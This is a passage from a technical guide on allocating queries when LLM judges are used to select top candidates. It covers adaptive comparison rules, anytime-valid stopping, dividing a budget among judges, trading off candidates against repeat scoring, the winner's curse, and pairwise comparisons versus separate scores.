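The same idea applies when the judge compares two candidates directly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference in their quality. The fitted model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each answer's quality. It also gives the chance that each answer belongs in the top m. The next query goes to the pair with the highest value of

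p(1 − p) × variance of the difference in quality × (doubt about the first + doubt about the second)

Here p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, so p(1 − p) is largest for an even contest. Doubt is the entropy of an answer's chance of belonging in the top m. It is zero when the answer is certainly in or out, and largest when that chance is 50%. An even contest between two answers that are almost certainly outside the top m therefore gets a low priority.

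Xu and colleagues tested the rule on sets of 30 answers with five to choose. They built the answers from true and false statements, so they knew which five were best. They also collected one verdict from each judge for every ordered pair, 870 per set, and let each rule buy 120 of them. Two of the judges had ten sets each, enough for a meaningful statistical test. The average recall was:

| How the next comparison was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B |
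|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' rule | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| LUCB | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Most informative pair anywhere in the ranking | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Every answer in turn | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| At random | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Thompson sampling, the closest competing method, draws one plausible set of candidate qualities from the fitted model and queries a pair at the cutoff in that draw. Because the draws differ, it spreads its queries over several closely matched pairs.

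The advantage over Thompson sampling and LUCB may not carry over to a real judge. The main test stored only one verdict per ordered pair, so repeating a comparison could not give a new answer. Xu and colleagues then simulated varying verdicts by drawing each one afresh from the judge's own probabilities. Their rule still had the highest average recall at every budget, from 0.64 with 60 comparisons to 0.83 with 320. It significantly beat taking the answers in turn at three of the four budgets, but its lead over Thompson sampling and LUCB was never statistically significant. They suggest that a deterministic rule tends to repeat the same pair until the model is refitted, while Thompson sampling varies its choices automatically.

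The evidence therefore supports concentrating queries on candidates near the cut, whichever of these rules the group uses. When Xu and colleagues removed the doubt term from their formula, recall with the Llama judge fell from 0.76 to 0.62, a much larger drop than when they removed either of the other terms. But good allocation did not make up for the judge's bias toward elaborate answers. Without a correction for that bias, the rule raised recall only from 0.50 to 0.51.

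### Knowing when to stop

Many groups will watch the scores and stop when the result looks clear. This is risky with an ordinary statistical test, because a 5% error rate applies to one test at a sample size fixed beforehand. If a group tests again after every query, each test adds another chance of a false positive, and with enough queries it would find a "significant" difference even between two equal candidates.

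*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) presents PACE, a method whose error guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. PACE ranks AI models by their accuracy on a benchmark, so a query is one model answering one question. Each possible top-K set has an imaginary account that starts at $1. Before each question, PACE bets part of the account that models outside the set will outscore models inside it. If the set is the true top K, these bets cannot make money on average, and the chance that the account ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. PACE therefore discards any set whose account reaches $20 and stops when one set remains.

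To save queries, each question normally goes only to models whose place is still in dispute, meaning that some surviving set disagrees with the current top K about them. Now and then a question goes to every model, which keeps the other estimates up to date. In simulations where the aim was to find the best three models, the average cost was:

| Models | Gap in accuracy between third and fourth | Queries |
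|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 percentage points | 716 |
| 12 | 10 points | 1,170 |
| 60 | 5 points | 7,065 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 26,156 |
| 12 | 0.5 points | 182,667 |

With ten models, PACE needed 37 times as many queries when the gap was one-eighth the size. The increase was below the 64 times expected from the inverse-square rule because PACE had to query more of the other models at the larger gap, an average of 4.35 per question compared with 2.16 at the smaller one. With 60 models, putting every question to every model would have taken eight times as many queries as PACE.

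Near-ties between real models can take tens of millions of queries to resolve. Among the 20 best models on the benchmark HellaSwag, the fifth led the sixth by six questions, or 0.06 percentage points. The version of PACE that queries every model needed 2.14 million questions on average, or about 43 million queries across the 20 models. Kuang and Xia prove that if two models tie exactly at the cut, any method that keeps its error rate to at most 5% has at most a 10% chance of ever stopping. The group therefore still needs a limit on queries.

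Deciding whether one candidate belongs in the top set can take far fewer queries than identifying the whole set. In the example with a gap of half a point, PACE needed about 460 queries to decide whether the leading model belonged in the top three, because it did not have to separate third place from fourth. A research group that mainly wants to know whether one favourite idea belongs in the top set could save queries in the same way.

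PACE doesn't transfer easily to 200 separately scored ideas. Part of its efficiency comes from comparing models on the same question, and the ideas have no shared questions. In one simulation, it needed 1,616 queries when the models' scores were strongly correlated and 5,659 when they were independent. It also keeps an account for every possible set, and the number of sets grows from 3,003 when choosing five models from 15 to about 22 quadrillion when choosing ten ideas from 200. The group could use PACE on a shortlist of about 15, but the guarantee would not cover good ideas left off the shortlist.

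When the candidates are whole systems, predictions can replace some of the queries. Tolochinsky and colleagues use patterns in the scores of many models to predict a model's scores on questions it has not yet answered. They correct the predictions with the real answers, so a poor prediction adds no bias. If predicted and real scores correlate at 0.6, the variance of the estimated accuracy falls by at least 36%. On real benchmarks, the method needed up to 46% fewer queries than a standard adaptive method to find the best model 95% of the time.

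### Several judges at different prices

A group with access to several judges also has to decide which one to query. As with separating two ideas, the best value comes from the judge with the lowest cost times variance, because the number of queries needed grows with the variance. That need not be the same judge for every idea. In this example, the prices are those of repeat queries with caching, and the standard deviations are invented:

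| Judge | Price | Standard deviation, idea X | Cost × variance, X | Standard deviation, idea Y | Cost × variance, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 cents | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.1 cents | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

The group should use Sol for X and Fable for Y. Splitting the money between the two judges gives a worse result than using the better one alone. With $1 to spend on X, the variance of the average is 0.0070 with Sol and 0.0103 with Fable. Spending half on each gives 0.0083, even when the group combines the scores with the best possible weights.

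*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that one judge per candidate is enough and works out how to divide the budget between candidates. Each candidate's share should be proportional to its cost times variance if the goal is to minimise the largest error, which with a single judge is ROBIN's rule. If the goal is to minimise the average squared error, the share should be proportional to the square root of cost times variance, so a candidate with 16 times the variance at the same cost gets only four times the money.

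Lee and colleagues' method for unknown variances starts with a trial phase, which tries every judge on every candidate to estimate the variances. It then spends the rest of the budget by this rule. It adds a fixed margin to each estimated standard deviation so that a candidate doesn't stop getting queries after a run of identical scores, as can happen in ROBIN-HOOD. Lee and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget the method does about as well as if the variances were known, and that no other method can do much better. The budget has to be very large, though. For 200 ideas and two judges, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1 and each query counted as one unit of the budget, the theorem applies from about 330,000 queries, half of them for the trial phase.

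The bigger problem for selection is the assumption that all judges have the same mean score for each candidate. If Fable's scores are half a point lower than Sol's, every idea that Fable scores loses half a point regardless of its quality. In Lee and colleagues' test of three judges on HelpSteer2, the errors levelled off above zero, which they think may reflect such differences. The test also gave all three judges the same price, so only the variances mattered. Xu and colleagues found that combining two judges in a model with a single bias term made the results worse.

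*Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* extends LUCB to cheap sources that may be biased. The extended algorithm widens each source's confidence interval by a known limit on that source's bias, then uses the tightest interval. A group rarely knows this limit for an LLM judge. It is safer to use one judge for all the ideas, chosen for the lowest cost times variance on a small sample, or at least to use the same judge for every idea near the cutoff.

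### When equal allocation is good enough

Adaptive allocation saves most when the group insists on the exact top ten. If it cares about quality lost, equal allocation soon becomes hard to beat. Suppose the judge's mean scores for the 200 ideas follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. By the rule that recovery equals the correlation between score and quality, with the judge's mean score standing in for quality, equal allocation achieves:

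| Queries per idea | Total queries | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 78% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 94% |
| 25 | 5,000 | 99% |

After 25 queries per idea, even perfect allocation could add only about one percentage point. With GPT-6 Sol and caching, those 5,000 queries cost $55, which is probably less than the cost of the time needed to set up and check an adaptive method. Any remaining shortfall in true quality would come mostly from the judge's bias.

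Equal allocation also makes sense when the budget allows only two or three queries per idea. A variance estimate from three scores is typically off by about 100%, so a rule like ROBIN-HOOD's would mostly respond to noise. Equal allocation is also reasonable once the group has cut the field to 20 ideas that are all close to the cutoff, because no idea is easy enough to need fewer queries than the others.

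With a budget in between, the group can get much of the benefit from a single cut. With 1,000 queries, for example, it could score all 200 ideas twice, then score the best 40 another 15 times each. Under the same assumptions, an idea right at the top-ten line has about a 12% chance of missing the shortlist, while the best idea's chance is typically below 0.1%. The 40 finalists each get 17 scores instead of the five they would get from an even split, which nearly halves the random error where the choice is close.

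## Is it better to score more candidates or to score each one more often?

The research group started with 200 ideas, but it could ask a model for more, or leave some unscored and use those queries to score the others more often. Adding candidates improves the best one in the pool, while scoring each more often makes the best one easier to find. When new candidates are free, it is usually best to score each one once or twice, or five to ten times if the judge is very noisy. More repeats are worthwhile when candidates are expensive.

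### When new candidates are free

Suppose the candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, and an unbiased judge adds a random error with standard deviation s to each score. The group queries the judge n times about each of N candidates and picks the one with the highest average score.

A perfect choice would be t × e(N) better than the average candidate, where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A noisy choice keeps a share of this gain equal to the correlation between average score and quality, so

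expected quality of the winner = t × e(N) × √(t² ÷ (t² + s²/n))

With 100 queries in all, the winner's expected quality, in units of t, is:

| Queries per candidate | Candidates | s = 0.5t | s = t | s = 3t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.82 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

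With a steady judge, the group should score as many candidates as possible, once each. When s equals t, two queries per candidate is best, but anything from one to five loses at most about 7%. When s is three times t, it is best to query 14 candidates about seven times each, and querying each candidate only once would lose 30%.

For the research group's ideas, with t at 1 point and s at 0.8, scoring 100 ideas once works as well as scoring 50 ideas twice. One model's answers to one prompt are usually more alike, so t is smaller and each answer has to be scored more times with the same judge. To estimate t and s, the group can score a few dozen candidates twice. The variance between repeat scores of the same candidate gives s², and the variance of single scores across candidates is t² + s². If the variance across candidates is 1.0 and s² is 0.64, t is 0.6 points and s is 1.3 times t.

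Keeping ten candidates instead of one strengthens the case for scoring more candidates, because the tenth-best candidate gets worse faster than the best one as the pool shrinks. Suppose the group has 200 queries, with t and s as above. To find a single winner, scoring 100 ideas twice each is slightly better than scoring 200 ideas once each (2.18 against 2.14 points above the average idea). To get the highest average quality across ten chosen ideas, scoring 200 ideas once each is better (1.59 against 1.51).

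As the budget grows, most of the extra queries should go to new candidates. When s equals t, the best plan for 100 queries is 50 candidates with two queries each. For 1,000 queries it is about 250 candidates with four each, and for 10,000 it is about 2,000 with five each. The winner's expected quality rises from 1.84t to 2.52t and then to 3.14t, so the second tenfold increase in budget adds slightly less than the first.

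Plant breeders face the same choice when they decide whether to plant more varieties or more plots of each. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) also finds that the value of a trial grows only with the logarithm of its cost, even with the best number of plots per variety. Breeders have often used too many copies of each candidate. In *Optimal number of ramets per clone in two clonal tests* (1996), a study of forest trees, six copies of each clone gave a 20% larger expected gain than the 18 copies that many trials used.

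All of this assumes that each candidate gets the same number of queries. Adaptive elimination makes the trade-off less severe, because it drops a poor candidate after only a query or two.

Bias weakens the case for repeats, which reduce only the random error. If the judge's bias also varies between candidates with a standard deviation of t, the best number of queries at s = 3t falls from about seven to about five. Bias can also weaken the case for more candidates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that always taking the highest score can over-optimise a flawed score. As the pool grows, the quality of the chosen answer then rises at first but later falls, because a large pool is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates.

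### When each new candidate costs money

If a new candidate costs as much as c queries, N candidates with n queries each cost N × (c + n). Suppose a model uses 4,000 output tokens to write an idea, including its reasoning. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices that costs 16 cents, about as much as four cached repeat queries. With a budget worth 100 queries, the best plans are:

| Price of a new candidate | Best plan, s = t | Winner's quality | Best plan, s = 3t | Winner's quality |
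|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50 candidates, 2 queries each | 1.84t | 14 candidates, 7 queries each | 1.13t |
| 1 query | 25 candidates, 3 each | 1.70t | 11 candidates, 8 each | 1.09t |
| 5 queries | 11 candidates, 4 each | 1.42t | 7 candidates, 9 each | 0.96t |
| 20 queries | 4 candidates, 5 each | 0.94t | 3 candidates, 13 each | 0.65t |

When a candidate costs as much as 20 queries, querying the judge only once about each one lowers the winner's expected quality without letting the group afford more than four candidates. If s equals t, the expected quality falls from 0.94t to 0.73t. Candidates are usually this expensive when each one is a long run by a research agent.

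### What bandit theory adds

Most bandit theory assumes that every candidate gets at least one query. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, study the case where there are too many candidates to query them all. Trying a new candidate takes only one query, and the learner has to decide how many to try, a choice they call the "arm selection tradeoff".

The answer depends on how rare excellent candidates are. Carpentier and Valko assume that quality has an upper limit and that a new candidate falls within ε of it with probability roughly ε^β. β is 1 if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and larger if excellent candidates are rarer. The best of K candidates typically falls short of the limit by about K^(−1/β).

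When β is below 2, the SiRI method tries a number of candidates proportional to B^(β/2), where B is the query budget. If β is 1, this is the square root of the budget, so with four times as many queries SiRI tries twice as many candidates and queries each one twice as often on average. When β is above 2, the number of candidates grows in proportion to the budget, apart from a logarithmic factor. SiRI queries each candidate once, then keeps returning to those that could still be the best, and finally picks the one it has queried most.

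The expected loss in quality shrinks roughly as B^(−1/2) when β is below 2 and as B^(−1/β) when it is above 2. Halving the loss takes about four times as many queries when β is below 2, but 16 times as many when β is 4. Carpentier and Valko prove that no method can do much better. The theory leaves out a constant, so we can use it to work out how a plan should grow, but not how many candidates to start with. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so it falls outside the theorem, but its very high values are so rare that it behaves like one with a large β. This agrees with the calculation above, where new candidates took up most of a growing budget.

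### Leaving out part of a fixed pool

If the pool is fixed, the group can save queries by scoring only a random part of it. Wang, Xu and Chan (2026), in *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models*, give the chance that M scored candidates out of N include all of the best m:

M/N × (M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (M − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

Scoring a random half of 100 candidates has a 50% chance of including the single best one, but only a 2.8% chance of including all of the top five. To have a 95% chance of including all of the top ten out of 200 candidates, you would have to score 199 of them, and even a 50% chance would require scoring 187. The probability of correct selection can't be higher than these chances, and may be lower, because the judge must still identify the best candidates among those it scores.

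The loss in quality is much smaller. With a perfect judge, scoring a random half of 200 ideas lowers the expected quality of the best one found from 2.75t to 2.51t. The decision to leave ideas out therefore depends on whether the group needs the very best ones or just very good ones.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show both effects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 answers to each of 1,000 school maths problems, and the software tried to pick the one that a reward model, a model trained to score answers, would score highest. To reduce the amount of scoring, a small decision tree predicted the scores from surface features such as length. When its predictions for a problem were all similar, as they were for nearly every problem, the software returned a random answer without scoring any. It picked the answer the reward model would score highest only 3.2% of the time, about the 1 in 32 expected by chance,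 yet 91.2% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 93.0% after scoring all 32. Most answers to an easy problem are correct, so choosing one at random reduces accuracy very little.

Scoring five random answers on those problems raised the match rate to 16.0%, close to the 5 in 32 that the formula predicts. On open-ended instructions, where answers differ more in quality, the same approach required scoring 69% to 85% of the pool and lost some quality. Research ideas are probably more like the open-ended instructions.

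### Writing solutions or checking them

In best-of-N selection, the same budget often pays for writing answers and for judging them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured how to divide it. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 competition maths problems. A version of the same model, fine-tuned to check solutions, then wrote up to 32 verifications of each one. A verification is a step-by-step check that ends in a yes or no, and the solution with the highest average verdict won. With S solutions and V verifications of each, the cost is

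cost = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. It was 2 for this verifier, so one solution with 32 verifications cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

The alternative was to write more solutions and take the most common final answer, without a judge. With 32 verifications per solution, the verifier needed a quarter as many solutions to match this majority vote. But when Singhi and colleagues included the computing power used for verification, it took eight times as much computing power to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Verification helped most on the hardest problems. With QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, verification took four times the computing power to match the vote and 16 times to improve on it by 2.5%. Majority voting can't be used for research ideas, because no two ideas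 share a final answer to count.

Singhi and colleagues then found the best combination of S and V at each budget and fitted a power law to each:

| Model | Best S grows as | Best V grows as | Effect of ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | budget^0.57 | budget^0.39 | 3.7 times the solutions, 2.5 times the verifications of each |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | budget^0.75 | budget^0.32 | 5.6 times, 2.1 times |
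| Llama 3.3 70B | budget^0.69 | budget^0.43 | 4.9 times, 2.7 times |

They conclude that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times faster than the number of verifications. This compares the exponents, whose ratios are 1.5, 2.3 and 1.6, so it doesn't mean that a group should have 1.5 to 2 times as many solutions as verifications. The direction agrees with the simple model above, in which a larger budget goes mainly to new candidates.

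The exponents may not apply to other tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adapted the rule for Llama 3.1 8B to stored answers by Llama 3.1 70B, each with accept-or-reject verdicts from eight LLM judges. Each extra verification came from a randomly chosen judge, a majority vote decided whether to accept the answer, and the software submitted a random accepted answer. One judge call cost as much as one answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each plan lost compared with the best split in hindsight:

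| Plan | MATH-500 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Singhi and colleagues' rule | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Split chosen from a small pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With the number of answers held fixed, using nine judge calls instead of one changed accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. The gains differ because extra calls help less when the judges make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those mistakes more likely.

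Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of adding candidates. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct MATH-500 answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers to a question are correct, 93.1 ÷ (93.1 + 50.7), or about 65%, of the accepted ones are correct. The chance of submitting a correct answer is 60% with two answers, 64% with four, and at most 65% with more. Using nine judge calls per answer would lower this limit to 64%.

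Checking can make results worse when there is only one candidate. On a benchmark of software bugs, Iyengar found that having a model accept or reject an agent's only patch for each bug lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected good patches and there were no others to use instead.

Iyengar's test covers different tasks and judges but not the strongest current models, so it is weak evidence about the best split for those models. The method should transfer better than the numbers. It used a pilot on half of the questions, with 32 answers of known correctness per question, to choose a split for the other half. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) argues that any fixed split still uses too much of the budget on easy questions or searches too little on hard ones, and proposes deciding when to stop for each question separately.

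### The winner's score is too high

The candidate with the highest score is usually good and also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The average score of the winner is e(N) × √(t² + s²/n) above the pool's mean, while its expected quality is lower, by

expected overstatement = e(N) × (s²/n) ÷ √(t² + s²/n)

When s equals t, the 100 queries from the first table give these results, in units of t above the pool's mean:

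| Plan | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, 1 query each | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 50 candidates, 2 queries each | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 25 candidates, 4 queries each | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| 10 candidates, 10 queries each | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

The winning score overstates the winner's true quality more as the number of candidates grows, and less as the number of repeats grows. The first plan has the highest winning score but not the best winner, so a group shouldn't compare plans by their winners' scores. For the 200 ideas, with a mean of 5 points, t at 1 and s at 0.8, the top idea after one query each would score 8.5 on average, but its true quality would average about 7.1.

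If every candidate gets the same number of queries, the curse does not change which one the group should pick. It does when the numbers differ, because an average of few scores is more likely to be high by luck. The fix is to pull each average towards the pool's mean:

estimated quality = pool mean + (t² ÷ (t² + s²/n)) × (average score − pool mean)

An idea with a single score of 8.5 then has an estimated quality of 7.1, while one that averages 8.0 over 25 queries has an estimated quality of 7.9, so the second is the better choice.

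To report how good the winner is, the group can score it again and ignore the scores used to select it. The average of 25 fresh queries has no winner's curse and a standard error of 0.16 points. It still includes the judge's bias, which may have helped the idea win.

The winner's curse does more damage when a system improves itself by repeated selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items in that set, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 items the loop never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The random error came mostly from which items were in the set,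 so running the same 16 again would have repeated most of it.

Established prompt optimisers have the same problem. GEPA, which rewrites prompts after studying their failures, chose its winner on 16 validation items in one test:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 unused items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting customers' requests) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
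| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

Testing each prompt on more items made the reported scores more accurate but did not always lead to better prompts. With 2,250 test runs, GEPA could compare 91 prompts on 16 items or nine prompts on 256 items. Comparing 91 prompts gave almost the same real gain on TREC (18.5 points, against 19.0 with nine prompts) and a larger one on Banking77 (3.7 against 0.8). In the Qwen loops, by contrast, going from 16 to 256 items raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points. Those loops ran for a fixed number of rounds, so the larger set did not reduce the number of candidates, but it required 16 times as many test runs.

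Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none beat keeping the best scorer over a whole run. They instead correct the reported gain by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items. This takes 128 test runs, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 items. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.

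### More test items or more runs of each?

When each candidate is a whole system, the group can spend money on new test items or on repeated runs of the same ones. If it runs each item R times and averages the scores,

variance of the average = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ R) ÷ number of items

cost = number of items × (cost of a new item + R × cost of a run)

Here the variance within items is the variance between runs of the same item. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is proportional to the product of the two brackets. One term in that product grows with R and another shrinks with it, and the product is smallest when the two are equal:

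best R = √((variance within items ÷ variance between items) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of a run))

The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a larger budget should go toward more items, with R unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a measure in which part of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats. If new items cost nothing to obtain, as when a benchmark has more items than the group's budget can cover, one run each is always best. To compare two systems on the same items, the group should use the variances of the difference between their scores.

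Writing new test items can be expensive. For a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) put the variance within problems at 0.28 times the variance between them, which gives

best R = 0.53 × √(cost of a new problem ÷ cost of a run)

Running every problem a second time is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. The paper puts the threshold at about 3.5, where the optimal number of runs per problem, R, passes 1, but the number of runs must be whole. Five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run.

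Results on other benchmarks also favour new items. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between items. It therefore recommends using all the available items before varying the prompt wording. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between coding tasks and repeated runs. With 1,100 outputs for each model configuration, its confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, which would need about twice as many outputs to match them.

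Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the choice directly on agents that search the web to answer questions. They compared an agent that adapts its later searches to what it has found with one that plans every search in advance. Each question could have several search runs, and a model could read the results of each run and answer several times. Three plans used almost the same number of tokens, about 34 million. The score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

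| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The plan with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the plan with five answers per search run and 12.6% lower than the plan with three search runs. The five-answer plan would need about 2.2 times as many tokens to reach the same standard error as the plan with the most questions.

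The formula for R gives the same result. To apply it to repeated answers, each search run is treated as an item, with a small adjustment because two runs share each question. With Ning and colleagues' variance estimates and token counts for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best number of answers per run is about 0.4, which in practice means one. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the data were too noisy to show whether one or two answers were better.

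Setting the temperature to zero cut the disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the extra questions were still needed. Most of the variance came from the questions and the searches, so the standard error of the comparison barely changed.

Counting dollars instead of tokens can also change the best plan. The plan with 446 questions needed 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the plan with 174. Adding questions was still better value than adding search runs at search prices of up to $1 per 1,000 requests. But Ning and colleagues could not establish, at any search price, whether adding questions was better value than adding answers, partly because prompt caching makes repeated answers cheaper.

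## Is it better to ask for scores or for comparisons?

Most of the methods so far have the judge score each candidate on its own. Comparing two candidates directly can separate ones that would both score 8, but each verdict covers only one pair, so ranking the whole group requires a way to combine many verdicts.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate i a strength β_i and assumes that

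chance that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 0.69 gives 67% and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. The software looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, by maximising

sum over all i and j of (number of times i beat j) × log(chance that i beats j)

Suppose idea A beats B in 10 of 15 comparisons, B beats C in 10 of 15, and the judge never compares A with C. The odds are 2 to 1 in both pairs, so the best fit gives C a strength of 0, B 0.69 and A 1.39. The odds multiply along the chain, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. The model can therefore rank two ideas that the judge has never compared with each other, as long as other comparisons connect them.

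Now suppose the group does compare A with C, and C wins 9 of 15. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the verdicts form a circle. If B's strength is set to 0, the best fit gives A a strength of 0.09 and C a strength of −0.09. A still ranks first, but its estimated chance of beating C is only 54%, so the circle appears in the fit as a near-tie.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They change after every verdict:

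new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 32. When two candidates with equal ratings meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16. The final ratings depend on the order of the verdicts, so a Bradley–Terry fit is better when all the verdicts are available at once.

### What the comparisons cost

Scoring 100 candidates once takes 100 queries, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 100 × 99 = 9,900. Each comparison also costs more than a score because the judge has to read two candidates. In Landesberg's tests, a comparison used 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with the instructions cached, comparing two of the research group's ideas would cost 5.7 cents, and scoring one idea again would cost 4.1 cents. All 9,900 comparisons would cost about $560, and scoring the 100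 ideas once would cost about $5.

Tournaments and sorting algorithms need far fewer comparisons:

| Scheme | Verdicts for 100 candidates | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | Full ranking |
| Merge sort | Up to 573 | Full ranking |
| Swiss tournament, seven rounds | 350 | Groups of candidates with equal records |
| Knockout, replayed for each further place | Up to 153 | Top ten, in order |
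| Knockout | 99 | One winner |

Using fewer verdicts makes each wrong one more harmful. In a knockout of 100 candidates, the best one may need seven wins in a row. If it has a 90% chance of winning each match, it has only a 48% chance of winning all seven. Taking the majority of three verdicts in each match raises this to 82%, but the tournament then takes 297 verdicts. A knockout also doesn't reliably identify the second-best candidate, which may have met the best one in the first round. To fill the next place, the group removes the winner and replays only the matches on its path, which takes at most six new verdicts.

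Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones by repeatedly comparing the candidates at the front. It never revisits a verdict, so a strong candidate placed behind a weak one can't be merged until the weak one has been. Quicksort splits the candidates by comparing each one with the same candidate, and a strong candidate that wrongly loses stays in the lower part.

A wrong verdict does less damage in a Swiss tournament, because the candidate loses only one win and the next round pairs it with others on a similar record. But many candidates finish with the same record. After seven rounds without draws, about six of the 100 candidates have six or seven wins and about 16 have five, so those 16 tie for the last four places in the top ten. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same verdicts separates many of them, because it accounts for the strength of their opponents.

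Another way to protect a sort is to repeat each comparison until the answer is clear. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank language models from human verdicts. Each pair of models has two imaginary betting accounts like those in PACE, one for each possible winner. The comparison ends when either account reaches 1/α times its starting value, so the chance of naming the wrong winner is at most α. A language model picks prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference. The method produced accurate full rankings with about 7% to 22% of the total evaluation budget.

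A strict error limit α is practical because the number of verdicts grows only with log(1/α). To keep the chance of any mistake in 573 comparisons below 5%, each comparison needs a limit of about 0.009%, which takes about three times as many verdicts as a limit of 5%. Near-ties take more verdicts, and a full sort has to settle even those far from the cut.

### Comparisons break ties

Landesberg tested both formats on 7,000 pairs of answers. In one, the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. In the other, it saw both answers and chose one or declared a tie:

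| Format | Ties | Agreement with the labels when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Comparisons did better than scores mostly because they produced fewer ties. If each tie is settled by a coin toss, scoring picks the better answer about 60% of the time and comparison about 80%. If scoring had produced as few ties as comparison, with no gain in accuracy on the untied pairs, it would have reached about 74%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but one answer was labeled better. Comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

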